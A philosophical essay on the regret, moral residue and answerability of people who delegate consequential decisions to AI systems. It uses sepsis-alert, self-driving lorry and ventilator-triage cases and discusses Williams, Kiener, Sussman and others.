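# Moral residue for humans who delegate consequential decisions to AI systems

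## Regret, guilt, moral residue and responsibility

Moral residue is what remains after a person makes a justified choice that leaves some moral claim unmet. It can be a feeling, a duty to do something about the claim, or both. Philosophers discuss it mostly in the context of moral dilemmas, where nobody could meet every duty. It is also relevant to people who delegate consequential decisions to AI systems, because they may choose carefully, do nothing wrong, and then learn that the system has harmed someone.

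Suppose a hospital manager is considering an AI system that reads patients' test results and warns ward staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her staff test it on two years of the hospital's records, then run it for three months alongside their usual practice. It misses fewer cases than they do. She approves it and puts a nurse on each ward in charge of its warnings. Eight months later, the system gives a low risk score to a man whose infection shows up in an unusual way. Nobody calls a doctor in time, and he dies. An inquiry concludes that a correct score would probably have saved him, but finds no fault in the testing or the approval.

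### What the manager may feel

In his essay "Moral Luck", reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, the philosopher Bernard Williams described the core of regret in the general sense as the thought "how much better if it had been otherwise". Anyone who knows of an event can have that thought about it. Williams also described a narrower kind, agent-regret, which people can feel only towards their own past actions or actions in which they took part. His best-known example is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own.

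For Williams, people can feel agent-regret about almost anything they caused through something they did intentionally, even if they didn't intend the result. The manager intended only to approve a useful system, but the death came about partly through that approval. Her regret is agent-regret only if she also sees the approval as her own act. If she looks back on her signature as she might on a stranger's, she regrets the death in the same way as the accountant. People also express agent-regret through their conduct, for instance by trying to make some kind of recompense.

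Guilt is the painful sense of having done wrong. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, an essay on Williams's formula, gives a typical thought for each of several related emotions. For guilt, the thought is roughly that I admit I did something wrong or bad and wish I had not. After the inquiry, the manager has nothing of that sort to admit, so guilt does not fit her. She can still wish she had bought a different system or waited another year, without reproaching herself for not doing so.

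Some people's connection to the death falls between the accountant's and the manager's. Ferguson (2024), in *Feeling Responsible*, describes "social-regret", the regret of someone who had no hand in a harm but has a tie to those who did. His example is a schoolgirl who learns that her grandfather helped to build the atomic bomb. A doctor at the hospital who had no part in choosing the system might feel something similar. It is not obvious whether a person who delegates a decision counts as having a hand in the harm. The lorry driver was at the wheel, whereas the manager signed eight months before the death, and a piece of software and a nurse came in between. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that everyone who contributes to a harm involving AI, however slightly, can fittingly feel agent-regret.

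Moral residue concerns the claim that went unmet. The dead man had a claim on the hospital's attention, and the good reasons for buying the system do not cancel it. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone justifiably fails to act on a reason, it does not disappear but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, but could not, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them another way, or at least apologise.

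Moral residue can arise without an accident. Suppose the money for the sepsis system would otherwise have paid for two more night nurses, and patients now wait longer for help at night. The purchase may still have been right, and the system may never make a mistake, but those patients had a claim too. Agent-regret, by contrast, requires a harm that came about through one's own agency. After the death, the manager may have both moral residue and agent-regret.

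### Five senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, distinguishes three senses of responsibility with one example. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is responsible in the sense that she caused the deaths. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also to blame, meaning she is a fitting target of resentment, reproach or punishment. Whether or not the tube breaks, she also has a duty beforehand to check that it has no cracks and that the room is properly sealed.

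The manager resembles the scientist with the fly in her eye, though the manager did less to cause the outcome. She too had a duty beforehand, and she fulfilled it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces duties of this kind to a person's role. Whoever deploys an AI system must assign a competent person to oversee it, and whoever supplies the system must make oversight possible. If nobody can oversee it properly, the duty is to postpone using it.

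A fourth sense is answerability, which means owing others an explanation or justification of one's conduct. If the manager is answerable, she has to give her reasons for acting as she did, not just report what happened on the ward. On Kiener's view, which he calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. The manager would then owe the man's family an answer, though it may be brief. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment, so on his view a person is not answerable for a decision that had no flaw in it.

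Owing compensation is a separate matter. Williams observed that people may accept that they should pay for damage they did not mean to cause simply because it would be unfair for the sufferer to bear the cost, and they may feel only general regret, or none. The law sometimes imposes strict liability, under which a person must pay or suffer a penalty however careful they were. Under strict answerability, as Kiener understands it, proof of care can avert blame and legal redress. Establishing who must answer therefore does not establish who must pay, and Baum and colleagues say that their account settles only who must answer. The hospital's insurer could pay the family in full, and the family still would not know why the manager had trusted the system.

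### The conditions for blame

According to *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), most moral philosophers agree that blame for a harm requires more than causing it. The person must also have had control over whether it happened and known that it would or could happen.

They agree less about what control is. On the simplest view, it depends on whether the person intended the outcome. For John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, it depends on whether the act came from the person's own ways of deciding and whether these respond to moral reasons. For Harry Frankfurt, it depends on whether the person wanted to have, and to act on, the desires that led to the act. The manager controlled her approval on any of these views, but it is much harder to argue that she controlled the score one patient received eight months later.

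The knowledge condition also covers people who did not know but should have. Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks ignorance can be culpable without such an act, if it came from the traits that make the person who they are. Suppose the supplier's manual described the unusual form of infection on page ninety, and the manager never read that far. Zimmerman would ask whether she skipped the page knowing she ought to read it. Sher might find her culpable because she is habitually careless about manuals, even if she never knowingly did anything wrong.

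She did know, though, that the system would miss somebody, because the trial had shown it. Her justification is that it would miss fewer people than the staff did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, from an excuse such as dizziness or coercion, which removes the blame for an act that was still wrong. They add exemptions for those, like young children, who cannot yet respond to moral reasons well enough to be blamed.

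### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn upset these conditions for everyone involved. His argument runs as follows.

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker hands control to the operator through the manual, which tells the operator what the machine will do. If I burn down my house with a candle, I am responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
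3. Learning machines spoil this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so people can only test it and watch what it does. Some systems also go on learning in use, by trial and error, and their makers have to put up with the errors.
4. Often no human can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information the human lacks, or operates where there is no expert.
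5. People will not give such machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be harms over which nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places with no senior pathologist. Its builders have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means more false alarms, which can cause healthy people a good deal of expense and misery. Requiring a doctor to confirm each result would defeat the program's purpose. The programmer has done the best anyone could, so Matthias thinks it unjust to hold him responsible for the false alarms.

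He also thinks a good test record does not help, because a statistic about how well machines usually perform is no guarantee against an error. This is convincing about foresight, because the manager learned from the hospital's trial roughly how many patients the system would miss, but not which ones. It is less convincing about blame, because the miss rate made her approval reasonable. But the argument does not depend on the system learning in use, since the sepsis system's weights would be just as hard to read if they never changed after installation.

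Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* limits the responsibility gap to blame, where people may want to punish someone but there is no suitable candidate. This differs from cases where the culprit exists but is unknown, as when someone steps in a stranger's chewing gum. It also differs from the "problem of many hands", where several people are to blame and it is hard to work out each person's share, as when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died.

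### A gap in control instead

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but there is no human whom anyone can blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there cannot be a reason to do the impossible, so the two conditions cannot both hold. This argument works against their definition but is weaker against Matthias, who concludes that blame would be unjust and could drop the claim that it is fitting without losing any step of his argument.

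Their stronger argument against responsibility gaps is an explanation of why people believe in them. Some harms are accidents, for which no one is to blame. Others result from someone's earlier wrongdoing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he could have chosen not to drive. With AI, the person at fault may be someone else, such as an engineer who was negligent months earlier.

On this view, people should worry about a control gap, which exists when the control a system actually has falls short of the responsiveness to moral reasons that it should have or imitate. Such a system exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, which the people who build, maintain and regulate it have a duty to prevent. If the hospital's trial was sound and the remaining risk acceptable, there was no control gap and nobody is to blame for the man's death. If the trial left out a whole group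 of patients, there may well have been one, and the manager may be to blame. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise locate the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in the machines. Even if nobody is to blame, it remains an open question what the manager should feel and whether she owes the family an answer.

### Authoriser and overseer

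The manager is the authoriser, who decides that an AI system may make or carry out a decision. The nurse in charge of the warnings is an overseer, whose job is to watch, approve or correct what the system produces. One person can be both. In Baum and colleagues' main example, a research-group leader lets a software agent handle her correspondence and reviews what it has done. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks similarly distinguish "enablers", who make it possible for an artificial agent to act, from "operators", who contribute directly to its decisions, but their enablers also include designers and regulators who never approved anything at this hospital.

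The manager and the nurse differed in what they knew and what they could control. The manager knew the error rate and could have refused the system, but she never saw the patient. The nurse, who did see the patient, could have called a doctor, but she did not choose the system and may not have known how often it was wrong. If she had forty patients to watch and no training in when to distrust a low score, she has an excuse, and some of the responsibility shifts to the manager. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can understand a system's limits, monitor it, and override or stop it, but a nurse cannot arrange most of these conditions herself.

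### Four questions about the manager

People often confuse four questions: whether a feeling fits, whether it is good to have, what the person owes, and what others may impose. An emotion fits if it matches its object. Ferguson takes this idea from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, and he separates it from any duty to feel the emotion. Agent-regret would fit what the manager did, but guilt would not.

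A feeling may help or harm whether or not it is fitting. Misplaced guilt might lead the manager to read every later incident report twice. Agent-regret might put her off approving anything again, including systems that would save lives. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* holds that such paralysis is neither sensible nor virtuous and that agent-regret should help people act more wisely afterwards, though whether it does is an empirical question.

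The manager might owe an explanation, an apology or a review of the system's other low scores, and she could provide any of these without feeling much. Whether the board may reprimand her, or the family may insist on a meeting, depends on them as well as on her. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and on restorative justice for ways to respond, without blame, to people who have caused harm through no fault of their own. It may be fitting for the manager to feel agent-regret even though the board has no right to demand that she show it. She may also have to visit the family even if the board has no grounds to reprimand her.

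## The lorry driver who was not at fault

Williams's lorry driver is sober and attentive, drives at a safe speed and maintains his lorry. A child runs out too close in front of him for anyone to stop, and he kills her. Everyone who sees it wishes it had not happened. The driver also wishes that he had not killed her. He may think he should have taken another road or set out ten minutes later, although there was nothing wrong with the road or the hour. He wants to make amends to her parents himself. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, compares him to a lecturer who has insulted a student. Just as an official statement from the head of department could not replace the lecturer's own apology, a payment from a common insurance fund could not replace the driver's own amends.

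The driver's friends will tell him that he could not have stopped in time. Williams thought they were right to try to help him see the accident more as a spectator would, but that he should need their help. We would have doubts about a driver who saw it that way at once, said at the roadside that it was very sad, and asked when he could leave. In a passage that Goetze quotes, Williams wrote that our sympathy for the driver presupposes "something special about his relation to this happening", which remains even though he was not at fault. He thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have feelings like the driver's. He also rejected the idea that rationality requires us to be without them, because he thought we could not detach ourselves from everything we do unintentionally and still be the same agents.

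The case is an example of what Williams and Thomas Nagel called moral luck, the problem that a person's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control. In the usual example, two drivers are equally drunk, but one gets home and the other kills a child. People blame the second far more. The lorry driver's case is a blameless version, because another driver may have been just as careful on a street where no child ran out. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, defends responsibility for outcomes within limits, but reports that many regard the very idea as a scandal. Nobody can rule out every accident, so it seems fairer to hold people responsible only for doing their best. Anyone who agrees will suspect that the driver's agent-regret is a mistake, even if they think well of the driver for feeling it.

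### Is it misplaced guilt?

The driver and a bystander may believe exactly the same things about the accident, including that nobody was at fault. If luck is all that separates them, it is hard to see why the driver should feel anything different in kind. Sussman thinks agent-regret looks like a confusion of two ordinary feelings, because it combines the self-reproach of remorse, which requires fault, with the innocence of plain regret, which anyone can feel.

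People who call it a confusion still have to explain why a driver without it would trouble us, and Sussman shows that they can. The driver has every motive to clear himself, so he ought to take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until someone less biased has looked into it. He should also consider that withholding an apology he owes would be an injustice, whereas giving an unnecessary one is usually a kindness. The parents will probably blame him at first. Arguing with them would be cruel, and letting them be angry with him gives them something to do besides grieve.

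On this account, agent-regret is a kind of provisional guilt that should fade once an inquiry has cleared the driver and the parents are calmer. A driver who never felt it would more likely be complacent or arrogant than unusually rational. The account explains much of Williams's case, including why the driver's friends are right to console him. But it also implies that the hospital manager who approved the sepsis system should feel no agent-regret once the inquiry has found no fault with her, and many people would expect her to feel it for longer.

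Sussman's own defence of agent-regret starts with the moments before the collision, when the lorry is about to kill the child. Although the driver is innocent, the child would be entitled to defend herself, even by firing a rocket launcher at him if she had one. A motorist waiting at the junction would be justified in ramming the lorry to save her, and the driver would be justified in defending himself against both. They have become enemies through bad luck, though none of them has done anything wrong. Afterwards they return to ordinary moral relations, and Sussman thinks they need to acknowledge this together.

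We have no ritual for the purpose, so we borrow apology and forgiveness. The driver asks the parents to forgive him, expecting them to say that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this to dinners with his much richer father. Sussman always offers to pay, knowing that his father will refuse and ought to, but the offer isn't empty. If the parents never absolve the driver, he isn't entitled to protest, though others may protest for him. After enough time, he may absolve himself.

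This theory explains why agent-regret has no positive counterpart. Suppose I stop a child to ask for directions and so keep her from stepping in front of a lorry. I will be glad, but I have no claim on her parents' gratitude, because we were never enemies and have no peace to make. The theory is harder to apply when harm comes about slowly and through other people. Sussman does say that a person can become an innocent enemy by sustaining or facilitating a threat, or even by a blameless omission, as when a doctor has good reason to think a sick patient is faking. It would not be wrong to force that doctor to help. By the same reasoning, the dying man's brother might have been justified in dragging a doctor to the bedside despite the low sepsis score. It is much less clear whether this makes the brother an enemy of a manager who signed a form eight months earlier.

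Susan Wolf avoids the charge of misplaced guilt by leaving guilt out of her account. In "The Moral of Moral Luck" she describes a virtue, which she says has no name, of accepting that our actions affect others in ways we neither intend nor foresee. A person with this virtue takes responsibility for more than is clearly their fault. Sussman asks why the virtue should concern the harm we do more than the harm we fail to prevent. He also thinks that, without self-reproach, the driver is left with little except the wish that he had not been the one driving, which his wife could share. The first objection is fair, but the second seems too quick, because Wolf's virtue includes a readiness to act, and only the driver can apologise for having killed the child.

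Marcia Baron's "Remorse and Agent-Regret" (1988) is another standard discussion. Wojtowicz's *The Purity of Agent-Regret* cites it for the point that agent-regret contains a thought about oneself, "I regret that I did it", and for a distinction between two kinds of case. The lorry driver has an accident, whereas Agamemnon, who must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon his war, knows beforehand that he will regret whatever he does. An executive who buys driverless lorries is somewhere between the two, because he can be fairly sure that one of the lorries will kill somebody but cannot know whom.

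Wojtowicz replies to the charge of misplaced guilt that the driver need not suspect himself of any fault. A person who wrongly believes he was at fault feels mistaken guilt, but the lorry driver can be certain that he drove well and still feel something a bystander does not. Wojtowicz tries to isolate this feeling with the case of a rifleman chosen for a firing squad by a fair lottery. The rifleman thinks the convict deserves to die and would be content to hear that another squad had shot him, yet he regrets having killed the man. Firing squads have often loaded one rifle with a blank so that each man can tell himself his shot was harmless. The practice would make no sense if the riflemen could regret only the execution and not their own part in it.

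Firing a rifle is deliberate, so Wojtowicz adds the case of a driver who accidentally runs over a politician he has long wished dead. The driver is pleased that the man is dead but appalled to have killed him. Wojtowicz offers two reasons why the driver might care that he was the one who did it. First, what we do matters to us apart from its results. An avenger, for example, would be disappointed to learn that his enemy had died of natural causes. Second, our actions change who we are, and the driver is now someone who has killed.

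The critic may answer that this is self-absorbed, since the driver is thinking about his own record when a man is dead. Wojtowicz replies that it depends on what else the driver cares about. Williams's driver can mourn both the child's death and having killed her, and he would be narcissistic only if he cared too little about her. The two examples make a good case that agent-regret is a distinct feeling with its own object, not misplaced guilt. They are weaker evidence that anyone ought to feel it, and Wojtowicz does not claim to have fully defended our tendency to feel it.

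The accidental killer he calls Patricia, after an article in *The New Yorker*, better shows what is at stake. The sun blinded her while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Wojtowicz stipulates that she was not at fault. Her friends cooked and cleaned for her and kept saying that it was just an accident, which made her furious. She wrote to the state's attorney asking him to lock her up. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* suggests that her friends' comfort made her sound like an object involved in the accident, while punishment would at least have treated her as somebody who had done something.

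Wojtowicz doesn't want anyone to punish the driver. He also rejects a proposal he finds in both Sussman and Jordan MacKenzie, that drivers like her should play the "bad guy" for the family's sake. She would have to repent of perfectly acceptable conduct, and the family might come to hate her more. It would also weaken the blame a drunk driver deserves. Her friends would do better to tell her that it was not her fault without suggesting that it was not her doing. The same advice would suit the colleagues of someone whose AI system has killed a patient.

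### The Lorry Driver Paradox

If agent-regret fits the driver, it is a further question whether he owes the family anything. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, approaches it through what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. In terms of his account of the case, they come to this:

- The driver owes the child's family a response that a bystander does not owe them.
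- He could owe them this only if he were morally responsible for her death.
- He is not morally responsible for her death, because he was not at fault.

Three claims about the driver cannot all be true: he owes more than anyone else, he can owe this only if he is already responsible, and a person without fault cannot be responsible. People who think agent-regret is simply a mistake can reject the first claim. David Enoch accepts the first but rejects the second. He argues that the driver is not responsible just after the accident, but can and should take responsibility by an act of will. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it. Kiener rejects the third claim and argues that the driver is responsible in the sense that he is answerable.

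The driver meets both of Kiener's conditions for strict moral answerability. He caused the death (the causation clause), and like everyone who drives, he had a duty to guard against hitting people (the obligation clause). Kiener suggests he could answer, "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". The driver owes the parents this answer even if they have read the police report and know that he took care, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

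Kiener argues for this from Gardner's idea that an unmet reason calls for the next best thing, but he has to stretch it. Gardner's parent did not take the children to the beach, whereas the driver took every precaution anyone could ask of him. Kiener replies that what happened still differs from what the precautions were meant to achieve. He then works out the next best thing from what the driver must not do, which is to call the death bad luck and say it has nothing to do with him. That would be disrespectful and would add what Kiener calls expressive harm, which people do when they fail to respond properly to a harm they have caused. By answering for the death, the driver accepts that he and the parents are no longer strangers, and gives them a right against him that they did not have before.

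Kiener presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, so it matters that there are other explanations. Sussman can explain the same apology by the need to make peace, without calling the driver responsible for anything. But Kiener's inference has some support. Sussman's ritual is complete when both sides have acknowledged that they are at peace, and it would be odd if the driver could reach that point without ever telling the parents what had happened.

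Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgment. It does if they later stand by their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to review the decision and change how they make such decisions. The driver had no reason for hitting a child that he could stand by, and he has nothing to change, so Shoemaker concludes that he is not answerable. Kiener replies that a person can be linked to a harm by what they caused, given their duties, rather than by what they thought.

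Some of this disagreement is about a word, since Shoemaker could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but refuse to call it answerability. Kiener has a second reply to those who deny that strict answerability is real moral responsibility. A responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent, which is why nobody finds a gap in the movements of the planets. If families could count on getting answers, his critics would have to explain what else the families need. He allows that blame is appropriate when the answers reveal a fault. Where nobody was at fault, families have no claim to a punishment, even if some want one and will not be content with an account.

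### From the driver to the engineer

If software had been driving the lorry in the same accident, the driver's closest counterpart would be the person supervising the software. *Driving with the Machine* (Story, 2022) describes a ride with a former student, Charlie, whose Tesla was driving itself with a test version of Full Self-Driving. The car turned jerkily and sometimes stopped in the middle of junctions. Charlie watched it closely, took the wheel when it did something egregious, and thought of himself and the car as a team. He said he would feel entirely responsible if he hit someone while not paying attention, and probably "at least mostly responsible" if he had been paying attention.

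Story has argued elsewhere that people who act together are open to moral luck, since each may share the praise or blame for what another does. He thinks users of self-driving cars are in a similar position, although the car cannot be responsible. The only users he is sure are to blame are those who were negligent. But he thinks even a blameless user should feel first-person regret about choosing to take the car out that day, which might lead them to apologise or make amends. He finds something unsavoury in a user who claims to be as blameless as a spectator. The claim may be true, but it leaves out the user's part in the accident.

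Suppose the lorry's owner is asleep in it while it drives, as its makers permit. She did not hit the child in the way the old driver did, but she can regret deciding to make the trip, as Story's user does. This is a weaker form of regret than the driver's, but it is still agent-regret because it was her trip.

Kiener's causation clause requires only that a person contribute to the harm, so she meets it. She also meets his obligation clause, because users must keep such vehicles within their limits and be ready to take over where necessary. On Goetze's view she is morally entangled with the lorry, because she decided where it went, the software decided how it got there, and it is hard to say where her agency stopped. Goetze compares this tie to the one between parents and their child who angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. If the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at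 the next table might, we would think they had not understood what it is to be a parent.

Goetze also applies the idea to Williams's driver, arguing that he is entangled with his own past self because he cannot be certain what he might have done differently. This is close to Sussman's point about self-doubt and has the same weakness. If an inquiry establishes that nothing the driver could have done would have saved her, the uncertainty is gone, but his special relation to the death remains. Entanglement seems to suit the owner better than the driver.

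The owner may instead have stayed at home while a dispatcher in an office sent the lorry down that street at that hour. The dispatcher's regret can be closer to a driver's than the owner's was. A driver might think "if only I had gone by another road", and the dispatcher can think "if only I had sent it by another road", because she chose the road. If another program chose it and she only clicked to confirm, she has less to regret, though she could still wish she had waited.

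The dispatcher contributed to the death. Whether she had a duty to guard against it depends partly on whether her job included keeping lorries away from streets they handle badly. Kiener does not need to settle this, because he assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general duty to guard against the risks that normally go with the activity. Without that assumption, a company could divide the work so finely that nobody's job included the safety of pedestrians, and nobody would be answerable.

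Goetze's view is more lenient here. A strong entanglement obliges a person to take responsibility, while a weak one gives them only some reason to do so. The strength depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity. A temporary dispatcher in her second week might therefore have some reason to write to the parents but no obligation to. On Kiener's view, she must answer if they ask her.

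Two years earlier, an executive bought two hundred of these lorries. Suppose he had good evidence that they would kill fewer people than human drivers, perhaps one every five years instead of one every two. Unlike the lorry driver, he expected a death. He cannot sensibly wish he had kept the human drivers, because more people would probably have died. But he can regret that this child died through something he did, just as Wojtowicz's rifleman regrets his own part in something he thinks was right. The executive may also have had moral residue since the day of the purchase, if he knowingly put some people at a new risk to spare others.

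The executive contributed to the death, and Kiener thinks that executives have a duty to give safety enough weight that commercial goals don't override it. Shoemaker's objection is much weaker here. Unlike the driver, who had no reason for hitting a child, the executive had a reason for accepting a certain number of deaths, and he may well stand by it. So he is arguably answerable on Shoemaker's test too. The family can ask him how he weighed a life against the price of a better sensor, and he ought to be able to answer.

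Kiener illustrates the engineer's position with two characters, Carol and Dan. Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, killing someone. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole death because it can't be divided between them.

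In a variation, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, and if it had not, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener thinks that only Dan is answerable and can fittingly feel agent-regret, because Carol's system never caused anything. This follows from the causation clause, but it means that Carol escapes answerability only by luck. Her faulty backup system is still in every other car, and her duty to fix it does not depend on whether it has killed anyone yet.

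Entanglement is strongest in the engineer's case. Goetze points out that even when a system learns for itself, its developers choose the data, set the goals that training rewards and decide when training is finished. They are also often the people best able to foresee harm and put it right. Goetze thinks they should apologise and explain, alter the system, review how they built it, and perhaps give up the contract. The lorry driver has nothing to correct, and Sussman says his apology need not include a resolution to drive differently. But an engineer will usually find something to change, even if nobody could have expected her to find it earlier.

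Measuring the tie by its importance to the person's identity creates a problem. An engineer who sees her work only as a way to pay the rent would have a weaker obligation than a colleague who lives for it, even though they wrote the same code. Goetze's point about who is best able to prevent harm avoids this result and is the better ground for the engineer's duty.

### Where responsibility stops

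The child's parents now have at least four people to question, and Kiener would add the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the consultants who assessed the risks. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. How much a person contributed to the harm may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the family should approach first, but not whether they are answerable.

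Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because nobody can hold all these people to account in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that somebody volunteer. If the executive takes responsibility, he gives the parents permission to hold him answerable, and they do him no injustice by doing so. Kiener's version avoids the complaint against Enoch, because the executive was already answerable and is not creating responsibility out of nothing.

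The dilemma may be less severe than Kiener makes it. Starting with the people who knew most or had the strongest duties is not arbitrary, and his own remark about whom to approach first suggests this. But he has no settled way to measure a causal share. If causing something means transferring energy to it, someone whose act was only one necessary part of a crash did less than someone whose act would have been enough alone, but if it means making a difference to whether the crash happens, the first person did more. A family would do better to go by people's roles than by their causal shares.

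A worse problem is that the list could go on for ever. The customer who ordered the goods contributed to the death, and so did the lorry driver's parents by having him. The obligation clause excludes most such people, because they had no duty to guard against road accidents, but it does not exclude everyone we might wish. Kiener mentions that the dead child's parents may also be answerable for their conduct. This is consistent with the clause, since parents have a duty to keep children off the road, but it is hard to imagine anyone demanding that they answer for it.

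Agent-regret has no obligation clause to limit it. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz argues that Patricia acted as an agent although she never meant to hit anyone, which raises the question of whether she is also the agent of everything that followed. He answers that there are stopping points, and takes one from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré: generally, if a later agent intervenes, the earlier one is no longer responsible. If Patricia had only injured the motorcyclist and a malicious passer-by had then stabbed him to death, the passer-by would have been responsible for the death. Wojtowicz does not try to list all the stopping points. It is enough for him that some exist, so that we can be agents of things we did not intend without being agents of every consequence.

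For people who delegate to AI, it then matters whether the software counts as a later agent. If it did, the dispatcher and the executive could regret the child's death only as spectators. Goetze gives good reason to think it does not, since present systems have no moral understanding and cannot be responsible for anything. Like a failed brake, they do not interrupt the dispatcher's agency.

Another person can interrupt the causal chain. Suppose that a saboteur blinds the lorry's sensors and the lorry kills the child. On Hart and Honoré's principle, the death is the saboteur's, and the executive who bought the lorry has no grounds for agent-regret. Yet the executive did contribute to the death, and if his duties included protecting the fleet from tampering, he meets both of Kiener's clauses. He would then owe the parents an explanation of how the saboteur reached the sensors.

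## Letting an algorithm decide which patient is treated

The lorry driver never chose between the child and anyone else, but in medical triage somebody has to choose. Suppose two patients in their fifties, Joan and Peter, reach an intensive care unit in the same hour with failing lungs. Either would probably recover on a ventilator and die without one. The hospital has only one left, and no other hospital can take them. The doctor on duty gives the ventilator to Joan, and Peter dies that night.

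The doctor didn't have to make the choice herself. A committee of senior staff could have made it by telephone, or she could have tossed a coin. The hospital could have bought an algorithm that scores patients from their records and assigns the ventilator to whoever scores higher. Whatever the method, someone with a claim to treatment would have died.

### The argument from moral residue

Ruth Barcan Marcus used almost the same case in a 1980 paper. As Greenspan (1983) reports, Marcus held that a doctor with two patients equally in need ought to save each of them, even though she cannot save both. More information would not help her, because neither patient has the stronger claim. Philosophers call this a genuine moral dilemma because neither obligation overrides the other, so whichever patient the doctor saves, she fails to do something she ought to have done.

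Many philosophers think that such cases are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an argument that, applied to the ventilator, runs like this:

1. The doctor ought to save Joan.
2. She ought to save Peter.
3. She cannot save both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
5. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

It follows from 1, 2 and 4 that she ought to save both, and from 5 that she can, which contradicts 3. Believers in dilemmas have to reject 4 or 5, and Bernard Williams rejected 4. A related argument is harder to answer. Saving Joan means not saving Peter, and if we ought to do something, it seems we ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. So the doctor ought not to save Peter, although she also ought to save him.

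Marcus replied that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. The doctor's rules are consistent in this sense because a doctor with enough ventilators could treat everyone, but that doesn't comfort a doctor who has only one.

Williams gave a reason for believing in dilemmas despite the logical trouble. In *Ethical consistency* (1965), he compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. John Danaher illustrates the comparison from his own life in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If he believes he married on a Friday and finds that the date was a Saturday, he drops the belief and nothing of it remains. If he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still wonder on the beach about New York. Williams thought moral conflicts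 were like conflicts of desire, so on his view the doctor's obligation to Peter does not disappear when she saves Joan.

The argument from moral residue starts with the guilt the doctor feels about Peter afterwards, which we think is appropriate. If she had saved Peter, she would have felt just as guilty about Joan, and that guilt would have been just as appropriate. But guilt is appropriate only if a person has done something wrong. So she would have done wrong either way, and the dilemma is real.

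Terrance McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replied that regret would be enough. It can be appropriate to regret any loss, even one that nobody could have avoided. Anyone who insists that the doctor should feel guilty, and not just regretful, is assuming that she did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The strength of her feeling doesn't show that she did wrong either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which McConnell also wrote, borrows Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely without thinking that she did wrong.

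If the doctor owes Peter's family an apology or an explanation, that doesn't prove wrongdoing either. The entry cites W. D. Ross's view that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised. It also cites Simon Blackburn's example of a coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team. A decent coach will still talk to Belinda and give her some tips.

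People who deny that moral dilemmas exist can add that the doctor's real obligation was to save one patient or the other, and she did. When a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, few of us think he is bound to do wrong. This seems right if doing wrong means deserving blame. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, points out that the less we mean by "wrong", the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. If doing wrong means only leaving somebody's claim unmet, McConnell could agree that the doctor did wrong whichever patient she chose.

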